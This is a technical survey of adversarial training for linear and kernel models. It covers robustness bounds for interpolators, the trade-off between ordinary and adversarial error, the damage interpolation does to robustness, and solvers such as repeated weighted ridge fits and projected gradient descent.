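Ribeiro and Schön tested both scalings on 200 observations whose features were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables. In this model, extra features improve ordinary predictions, and the error is lower when features far outnumber observations than when there are fewer features than observations. Adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks also fell. Under per-feature attacks with δ = 0.1, adversarial risk grew in proportion to p with the first scaling and stayed almost constant with the second. They point out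 that several influential examples of fragility in high dimensions, including one by Goodfellow and colleagues, use per-feature attacks whose size scales with the Euclidean length of the input.

Another experiment used the first scaling with 100 observations and added a penalty or adversarial training. Under ridge regression, ‖β‖₁ kept growing with p at every penalty weight. Euclidean adversarial training behaved the same way for small δ and set every coefficient to zero for large δ. The lasso and per-feature adversarial training stopped the growth, so a penalty in the right norm prevents the adversarial risk from rising without limit.

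Part of this success is trivial, though. With enough features, both methods shrink ‖β‖₁ to zero, and the resulting model is robust because its predictions don't depend on its inputs. This happens because a model needs larger coefficients to make the same predictions as the features shrink, while the penalty per unit of coefficient stays the same.

### The robustness gap of an interpolator

Adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator for every δ up to the interpolation threshold, written δ̄ here. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to bound how much an attack of size δ_test can hurt the interpolator on new data:

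√(adversarial risk) − √R ≤ (δ_test/δ̄) · √(attacked training loss at δ̄).

An interpolator has no training residuals, so its attacked training loss at δ̄ is δ̄²‖β‖\*², and the right-hand side is simply δ_test‖β‖\*. The bound restates the general limit on attacked error in terms of the threshold. An inequality in the paper's appendix, δ̄‖β‖\* ≤ mean|y|, makes it easier to interpret:

√(adversarial risk) − √R ≤ (δ_test/δ̄) · mean|y|.

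An attack a tenth as large as the threshold therefore adds at most a tenth of the average absolute response to the root mean squared error. In all the paper's examples, adding features raised the threshold relative to the typical input size, which improved the guarantee. If the interpolator minimises the Euclidean norm and the attacker has per-feature limits, the first bound grows by a factor of √p.

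A small gap doesn't imply a small error, because the bound doesn't limit R. On the wheat data with 1,000 genetic markers, the tuned lasso and per-feature adversarial training predicted clean data much better than the interpolator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. The difference largely disappeared as the number of markers grew.

### Choosing the training attack size

Ribeiro and colleagues found that training with the attack size the model will face does not always give the lowest adversarial risk.

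One reason is that a model's residuals are smaller on its training data than on new data. With half as many features as observations, and independent normal features, least-squares residuals are typically twice as large on new data. The term 2δ‖β‖\*·mean|e| is then half as large on the training data as on new data, so training at δ_test puts too little weight on the norm. The discrepancy vanishes with unlimited data, because the training loss then equals the adversarial risk.

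A modeller can choose the perturbation size for training by cross-validation, computing the average of (|e| + δ_test‖β‖\*)² on held-out data for each candidate. Because the formula is exact, this takes no more computation than an ordinary error.

### The trade-off between ordinary and adversarial error

Even with unlimited data, the coefficients with the lowest adversarial risk usually differ from the true ones. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, work out the best possible combinations of the two errors for independent normal features with variance one and Euclidean attacks. With true coefficients β⁰ and noise of variance σ², the errors are

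R = σ² + ‖β − β⁰‖₂²

adversarial risk = R + 2√(2/π) · δ‖β‖₂√R + δ²‖β‖₂².

Both errors depend on β only through its distance from β⁰ and its length. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to β⁰ points in the same direction as β⁰. The best compromises are therefore multiples cβ⁰, with c between 0 and 1. Javanmard and colleagues give equations for c for any relative weighting of the two errors.

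As a numerical example, suppose the true coefficients are the least-squares coefficients of the small data set, (3, 0.5), the noise has standard deviation 2, and δ = 0.5.

| Factor c | Coefficients | Ordinary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0.5) | 4.00 | 11.17 |
| 0.9 | (2.7, 0.45) | 4.09 | 10.38 |
| 0.8 | (2.4, 0.4) | 4.37 | 9.91 |
| 0.66 | (1.98, 0.33) | 5.07 | 9.68 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.25) | 6.31 | 9.94 |

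Shrinking the fit by 10%, from c = 1 to c = 0.9, lowers the adversarial risk by 0.78 and raises the ordinary error by only 0.09, because the ordinary error is at its minimum at c = 1 and changes little nearby. Shrinking from c = 0.8 to c = 0.66 lowers the adversarial risk by 0.23 but raises the ordinary error by 0.70. Below c = 0.66, both errors increase.

For attacks of moderate size, the trade-off exists only because the responses are noisy. Without noise, the true coefficients leave no residuals, while shrinking them creates residuals that the attack can enlarge. In that case, the true coefficients minimise both errors for every δ up to √(2/π), about 0.8 standard deviations of a feature.

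When the perturbation to each feature is limited separately, the same reasoning applies with ‖β‖₁ as the length of β. The best compromises are then the lasso solutions for this model with unlimited data, and they can be sparse.

With limited data, adversarial training cannot reach the best combinations of standard and adversarial error. Javanmard and colleagues derive its exact errors in the limit where the numbers of observations and features grow in a fixed ratio. Adversarial training gets closer to the optimal tradeoff curve between the two errors as the number of observations per feature increases.

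Their analysis also explains why adversarial training hurts ordinary accuracy in some experiments but not in others. Compared with standard training, it lowers ordinary error when there are fewer observations than features and raises it when there are enough observations. Like a penalty, it helps when the main problem is fitting noise, and it only adds bias when the data already determine the coefficients well.

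### Classification with fragile and robust features

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analyse linear classifiers in a similar limit. They split the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but the attacker can push across the decision boundary.

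These errors depend on the angle between the fitted and true coefficients and on the ratio of the dual norm to the standard deviation of the score xᵀβ. Shrinking all coefficients by the same factor gives the best compromises in regression, but it changes neither of these quantities. It therefore has no effect on a classifier's errors, since the classifier uses only the sign of the score.

This helps explain one of the paper's main results, that if all features have the same variance and the attacker can move them equally, adversarial and ordinary training lead to the same errors when data are plentiful. The difference in errors shrinks at least as fast as the ratio of features to observations. Tanner and colleagues say this result covers the setting of Javanmard and colleagues. The features and the attack match, but Javanmard and colleagues study regression, where the size of the coefficients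 matters and the trade-off remains even with unlimited data.

Adversarial training makes a lasting difference when some features are more fragile than others. In one simulation, half of the feature types had variance 5 and the other half 0.2, so the same perturbation was five times as large relative to the low-variance features. Giving these fragile features more protection during training reduced the boundary error but raised the ordinary error. The paper proves that the sum of the two errors falls when the attack is weak enough.

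Robustness also depends on the direction of the attack. If the attack mostly moves inputs in directions unrelated to the labels, training can remove the model's dependence on those directions, and the boundary error falls to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. Training can't do this for an attack along the true coefficients, because correct classification depends on that direction, so the modeller has to search for the best attack size to use in training.

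Tanner and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The error rate was 3.96% on clean images and 6.35% under an unrestricted attack. Attacking only the fragile components of the images raised it to 5.95%, and attacking only the robust components raised it to 4.27%. These results only weakly support the theory, because they chose the cutoff between fragile and robust by hand so that the fragile components would explain most of the boundary error.

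### When one gradient step has the wrong length

The fast gradient method is exact for Euclidean limits, but Tanner and colleagues also use it when the attacker can move some features further than others. Suppose the limit is

√(Σⱼ Δxⱼ²/vⱼ) ≤ δ,

so that the attacker can move feature j by up to δ√vⱼ if the other features stay fixed. The permitted region is an ellipse instead of a disc. The largest possible shift in the score and the shift in their FGM version are

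exact: δ√(Σⱼ vⱼβⱼ²)

FGM: δ Σⱼ vⱼβⱼ²/‖β‖₂.

Both perturbations point in the same direction, with entries proportional to vⱼβⱼ. They differ in length because FGM divides by the Euclidean norm of β, which is the wrong norm for an ellipse. With v = (4, 0.25) and β = (1, 0), the largest permitted shift is 2δ, but FGM produces 4δ, which exceeds the limit. With β = (0, 1), the largest permitted shift is 0.5δ, and FGM produces half of that. If every vⱼ is 1, the formulas agree.

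Training with this version of FGM therefore penalises the easily moved features too heavily and the others too lightly. This may be why the choice of which features to protect mattered more under FGM in the paper's simulations, although the overall behaviour was similar. The FGM term is also not convex when the largest vⱼ is more than twice the smallest, so the training objective may have several local minima. Dividing by √(Σⱼ vⱼβⱼ²) instead of ‖β‖₂ would fix both problems and make the single step exact again.

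### Does interpolation damage robustness?

The bound of Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that interpolators are reasonably safe, but Peng and Yang (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They study nonparametric regression, which assumes only that the true function is smooth, and keep the number of features d fixed while n grows. Their results apply to every method that fits the training data exactly, or to within a fixed multiple of the noise.

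An interpolator passes through every noisy training response, so an attacker can cause a large error by moving a new input onto a nearby training point with large noise. The error therefore includes an extra term, the average over new inputs of the largest squared noise among training points within distance δ.

The number of training points within reach is roughly proportional to nδᵈ. If nδᵈ goes to zero, the extra term is of order nδᵈ, so it vanishes too. Otherwise, the error cannot go to zero, and it grows without limit once nδᵈ exceeds a certain multiple of log n.

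Suppose two features are spread evenly over a unit square and an attacker can change each by up to 0.05. The attacker can reach about 1% of the training points, which is one point on average with 100 observations and 100 points with 10,000. The largest noise among those 100 points is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. More data therefore makes the interpolator less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

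Their simulations show the same effect. In one, with δ = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 observations lowered the error of a local polynomial fit under attack from 0.191 to 0.121. The same increase raised the error under attack of an interpolator that is optimal on clean data from 1.233 to 2.246.

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, the median error on clean test data rose by 14%, while the median error under attack more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The increase was smaller when the network used all seven predictors, as the theory suggests, because training points lie further apart in higher dimensions.

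These results do not contradict the bound for linear interpolators, because the two settings hardly overlap. A linear model can fit noisy data exactly only if it has at least as many features as observations, so the number of features must grow with n for it to keep interpolating, and Peng and Yang's rates do not cover that case. A linear model also can't have a narrow spike at a training point, since moving the input by δ changes its prediction by at most δ‖β‖\*.

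The two lines of work also measure error differently. Peng and Yang compare the attacked prediction with the true function at the original input, so noise in the new response does not count. By that measure, the trade-off described by Javanmard and colleagues disappears for δ up to 0.8, because the formula is the same as in the noise-free case. Interpolation does damage because the training responses are noisy, and a model can avoid that damage by fitting them less closely.

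Fitting noise also makes linear interpolators less robust. Ribeiro and Schön found that, when inputs have a fixed Euclidean length and features far outnumber the n observations, ‖β‖₂² grows roughly in proportion to n. The inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so fitting each new response adds a separate component to the coefficient vector. More training data therefore strengthens the attack here too.

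Peng and Yang cite two further results for linear models. Donhauser and colleagues (2021) showed that the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm has a higher adversarial risk than ridge regression with a positive penalty. Hao and Zhang (2024) showed that this interpolator's adversarial risk can grow without limit even as its ordinary predictions approach the best possible accuracy.

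## Computing the adversarially trained fit

The exact formula for the worst attack makes adversarial training a convex minimisation problem, but plain gradient descent works poorly because the loss has kinks. Faster methods either move the kinks out of the loss or replace the problem with a series of ridge regressions.

### The FGSM training loop

The simplest method comes from neural network training. It starts from some β and repeats three steps:

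1. Compute the residuals and the FGSM perturbation of every input, Δxᵢ = −δ sign(eᵢ) sign(β).
2. Holding the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the mean squared error on the perturbed inputs with respect to β.
3. Multiply this gradient by a step size and subtract it from β.

Holding the perturbations fixed in step 2 does no harm. Because each attack is the worst possible, the result equals the gradient of the adversarial loss itself, wherever that gradient exists. Write aᵢ for the residual of observation i after the attack. The gradient for coefficient j is then

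−2 · mean of xᵢⱼaᵢ + 2δ · mean|aᵢ| · sign(βⱼ).

Most refinements of adversarial training for neural networks improve the search for the perturbation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in their paper on algorithms that these refinements do not help for linear regression, because one FGSM step already finds the exact worst-case perturbation.

Step 3 is difficult because the gradient is discontinuous. Its first term jumps when a residual changes sign, and its second term jumps when βⱼ does. The gradient shrinks near a smooth minimum, which shortens the steps, but it keeps its size near a kink, so a fixed step size overshoots.

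In the small data set at δ = 0.3, the second coefficient should be zero. With a step size of 0.1, the loop ends up cycling through about 0.24, 0.13, 0.04 and −0.03. Three steps bring the coefficient down across zero, and the fourth throws it back up. A smaller step size narrows the cycle but takes longer to get there. To converge, the loop needs a step size that shrinks over time, and the general guarantee for convex losses with kinks is then an error of order 1/√k after k steps. (Error here means the gap between the current loss and the smallest possible loss.)

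### Regression as a series of ridge fits

For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues use an identity known as the η-trick. For positive a and b,

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

and the minimum is at η = a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, for example, η is 0.75 and the two terms are 12 and 4, which add up to 16.

The adversarial loss for one observation is the square of |eᵢ| + δ|β₁| + … + δ|βₚ|, and the same identity splits it into p + 1 separate squares. If we hold the splitting fractions fixed, what remains is a ridge regression with weights, which has an exact solution. If we hold the coefficients fixed, the best fractions have a formula. The algorithm alternates between the two:

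1. Choose β to minimise (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ² + Σⱼ gⱼβⱼ².
2. Set wᵢ = (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)/|eᵢ| and gⱼ = δ · mean(|e| + δ‖β‖₁)/|βⱼ|.
3. Repeat until the coefficients settle.

The update printed in the paper omits the δ in front of ‖β‖₁. For Euclidean attacks, ‖β‖₂ replaces ‖β‖₁ in wᵢ, and all coefficients have the same ridge weight, δ² + δ·mean|e|/‖β‖₂, which is the effective penalty weight found earlier.

In the small data set at δ = 0.1, starting from the least-squares coefficients, the fits run as follows.

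| Fit | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3 | 0.5 |
| First weighted ridge fit | 2.813 | 0.357 |
| Second | 2.777 | 0.308 |
| Third | 2.771 | 0.288 |
| Adversarially trained solution | 2.770 | 0.270 |

Each fit removes at least half of the remaining error in the second coefficient.

A ridge fit almost never returns an exact zero, so a coefficient that should be zero only shrinks towards it. Its ridge weight grows as it shrinks, and near the solution each fit multiplies it by

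|mean of xᵢⱼaᵢ| / (δ · mean|aᵢ|).

This ratio compares the two sides of the earlier test for a zero coefficient, and it is below 1 when the feature strictly satisfies the test's inequality. For x₂ at δ = 0.3 it is 0.5/0.798, or about 0.63, so about fifty fits bring the coefficient below 10⁻¹⁰. In practice the user has to choose a threshold below which a coefficient counts as zero.

The formulas for the weights divide by |eᵢ| and |βⱼ|, and adversarial training can make both zero. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore replace each term a in the split with √(a² + ε), using ε = 10⁻²⁰ in their experiments. They prove that the algorithm converges for any positive ε, and its solution approaches the exact one as ε goes to zero. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026), which uses the same solver for the regressions inside a larger algorithm, calls this smoothing a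 critical implementation detail.

The proof gives no convergence rate for regression. The evidence for speed is a comparison in which gradient descent on the closed-form loss had an error of 10⁻⁶ after 10,000 steps, while a version of the new algorithm had an error of 10⁻¹⁰ after 100. Each of its steps needed a similar number of gradient evaluations.

### Running times and the wheat genomes

The cost of a weighted ridge fit depends on how we arrange the algebra. The direct formula solves a system of p equations and takes on the order of p²n + p³ operations. An equivalent formula solves n equations instead:

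β = G⁻¹Xᵀ(XG⁻¹Xᵀ + nW⁻¹)⁻¹y,

where W and G are diagonal matrices holding the weights wᵢ and gⱼ.

 This version takes on the order of n²p + n³ operations, so the cost depends mainly on the smaller of the two dimensions.

For the wheat data, with 504 observations and 55,067 markers, the second formula needs about 12,000 times fewer operations than the first. When Ribeiro and colleagues timed this problem, the algorithm finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general package for convex optimisation, had not converged after a day.

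| Parameters | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY, commercial solver MOSEK | Repeated ridge fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

The new algorithm is only about four times as fast as the default solver at 30,000 parameters. That gap doesn't explain why the default solver ran for more than a day at 55,067 parameters, so another problem, such as a shortage of memory, probably slowed it.

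When n and p are both large, even the faster formula is slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues solve each ridge problem only approximately, with a few conjugate gradient steps starting from the previous coefficients. Solving it exactly would waste computation because the weights are about to change.

### A smooth problem for classification

In logistic regression, the attacked loss is the average of log(1 + exp(δ‖β‖₁ − mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the margin. The only kinks come from ‖β‖₁. Ribeiro and colleagues replace that term with a new variable t and minimise

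(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(ρt − mᵢ)) subject to ρt ≥ δ‖β‖₁,

where ρ is a constant that puts t on a similar scale to the coefficients. Raising t only increases the loss, so at the solution ρt equals δ‖β‖₁ and the two problems agree. The loss is now smooth in β and t together, and the kinks lie on the boundary of the permitted region.

Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest permitted point. For per-feature attacks, this projection raises t by ρμ and moves every coefficient towards zero by δμ, stopping at zero, with μ just large enough to satisfy the constraint. Suppose ρ = 1 and δ = 0.5, and a gradient step gives β = (2, 0.1) and t = 0.5. The constraint requires t to be at least 1.05. With μ = 0.4, the projection gives β = (1.8, 0) and t = 0.9. Unlike the ridge fits, this method produces exact zeros during the iterations.

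| Method for classification | Operations per step | Guaranteed error after k steps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with gradient descent | pn | 1/√k |
| Projected gradient descent | pn + p log p | 1/k |
| Projected gradient descent with momentum | pn + p log p | 1/k² |
| FGSM, one observation per step | p | 1/√k |
| SAGA, one observation per step | p + p log p | 1/k |

To cut the guaranteed error by a factor of 100, the FGSM loop needs 10,000 times as many steps, while projected gradient descent needs 100 times as many, or 10 times as many with momentum. SAGA stores the latest gradient for each observation and uses the average of these gradients to make its steps less random. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend it for large samples, although in their software it computes a projection for every observation and its running time grows quickly.

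In regression, the same substitution turns the loss into the mean of (|eᵢ| + ρt)², which still has a kink wherever a residual is zero.

### Kernel regression with perturbed features

Kernel regression fits a nonlinear function by mapping each input x to a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x) and fitting a linear model f to those. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), so the computer never has to write the features out. The worst change to x itself has no simple formula in such a model. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* lets the attacker change φ(x) instead, by a vector of length at most δ. The model is linear in φ(x), and the training loss is therefore

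(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the length of the coefficient vector in the feature space.

This loss is at least as large as the loss under any input change that moves φ(x) by no more than δ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖₂²), that covers every change with

‖Δx‖₂ ≤ √((1/c) · log(2/(2 − δ²))).

With c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.071. (The paper's table has δ in place of δ², which would give 0.23 and overstate the protection.)

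The solver uses the Euclidean version of the repeated ridge fits, with kernel ridge fits in place of ridge fits. Each fit takes on the order of n³ operations, and a few fits are usually enough. The solution is a weighted kernel ridge fit, so the attack shrinks the function as a whole and does not select features. An extension gives each of several kernels its own limit. Its loss contains the sum of the kernels' norms, as in the group lasso, so the fit can drop whole kernels.

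The paper bounds the error at the training inputs, assuming normal noise of standard deviation σ and a true function of norm R that the kernel can represent. For adversarial training with δ proportional to 1/√n, the bound is of order σR/√n. Kernel ridge regression has the same bound if λ is tuned to σ/R, but if λ is only set proportional to 1/√n, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. When σ is ten times R, this untuned bound is about ten times as large as the tuned one. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that untuned kernel ridge regression does that much worse.

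The method matched or beat cross-validated kernel ridge regression in the benchmarks. Cross-validation tried 20 settings for kernel ridge regression and 5 for adversarial training, but the saving in computing time is less than fourfold because each adversarial fit involves several ridge fits. The paper also reports attacks on the models that predict the age of abalone. The table gives R² on test data.

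| Training method | No attack | Euclidean distance at most 0.1 | Each feature at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Perturbed features, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Perturbed features, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Perturbed inputs, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

The default δ made the fit much more robust than kernel ridge regression without reducing clean accuracy. Training directly on perturbed inputs barely helped, even against the kind of attack it was meant for. The paper suggests this is because the perturbed-feature loss is easier to optimise. The input-perturbation baseline may also have been weak, as its training attack size is 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the table.

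### Stochastic gradient descent under Euclidean attacks

Stochastic gradient descent uses one observation per step, and its path varies randomly from run to run. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, works out the exact curve that the adversarial risk approaches as the number of features grows. The result assumes that each step uses a new observation, the features are normally distributed, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features.

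For linear regression with mean-zero features, the average update is that of ridge regression with a changing step size and penalty weight. Both depend on the ratio q = ‖β‖₂/√R, where R is the ordinary error on new data:

effective step size = step size × (1 + 0.8δq)

effective λ = (δ² + 0.8δ/q)/(1 + 0.8δq).

The constant 0.8 is √(2/π) rounded. For normal residuals, the numerator of λ is the conversion formula derived earlier under sign balance. The denominator corrects for the dependence of the residual signs on the features, which shrinkage creates. While the model fits badly, q is small and the penalty is strong. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective step size grows.

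If q settles down, the coefficients approach a ridge solution. For independent features, a coefficient βⱼ⁰ on a feature with variance vⱼ becomes

βⱼ⁰ · vⱼ/(vⱼ + λ).

At λ = 0.5, a feature with variance 2 keeps 80% of its coefficient and one with variance 0.1 keeps 17%. Sabelli assumes that q converges and supports this with simulations but no proof.

The limit also depends on the step size. For very small steps, noise-free responses and independent features of variance one, training recovers the true coefficients up to δ ≈ 0.80 and sets them all to zero from δ ≈ 1.25 upwards. In between, it shrinks them all by the same factor, which is one half at δ = 1. The lower threshold agrees with the one found by Javanmard and colleagues.

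In adversarial training, no constant step size guarantees that every step brings the coefficients closer to the best ones, even when the responses have no noise. A small enough constant step does guarantee this for ordinary least squares without noise, because all the errors are zero at the solution. Under attack, some errors remain at the solution, so single observations keep pushing the coefficients away from it.

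### Large steps in logistic regression

Suppose some β classifies every training point correctly even under attack. The logistic loss then has no minimum and the coefficients grow without bound, so we ask which direction they take. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that under per-feature attacks, gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the direction with the largest worst-case margin. Earlier proofs needed step sizes exponentially small in the number of features.

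Convergence to the limiting direction is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance from it is at most of order log(log t)/log t, and one example shows that this rate cannot be improved. The example has two points of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and δ = 0.25. Ordinary training tends towards coefficients in the ratio 2 to 1, but adversarial training tends towards the direction (1, 0) because an attacker can cancel the second feature of the first point completely. The second coefficient still grows, but more slowly than the first. By the formula, it is about 19% of the first after a million steps and 12% after a trillion, so a model whose training stops early has weight on a feature that the limiting solution ignores.

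Feng and Paudice also prove that no rate for the loss holds across all such data sets. For any δ below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, they construct a single observation on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. The observation has one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ others far smaller than δ. The coefficients of the small features should be zero, but gradient descent keeps moving them across the kink, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the useful feature. The loss on this observation also increases infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

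The construction requires T to exceed 64/δ, or more than 16 million features. On any fixed data set that meets the separability condition, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t. The result also concerns plain gradient descent on the loss with kinks. The projection used by Ribeiro and colleagues can set the small coefficients to exactly zero. Given this, the standard bound for projected gradient descent gives a loss of order (log k)²/k after k steps, however many small features there are.
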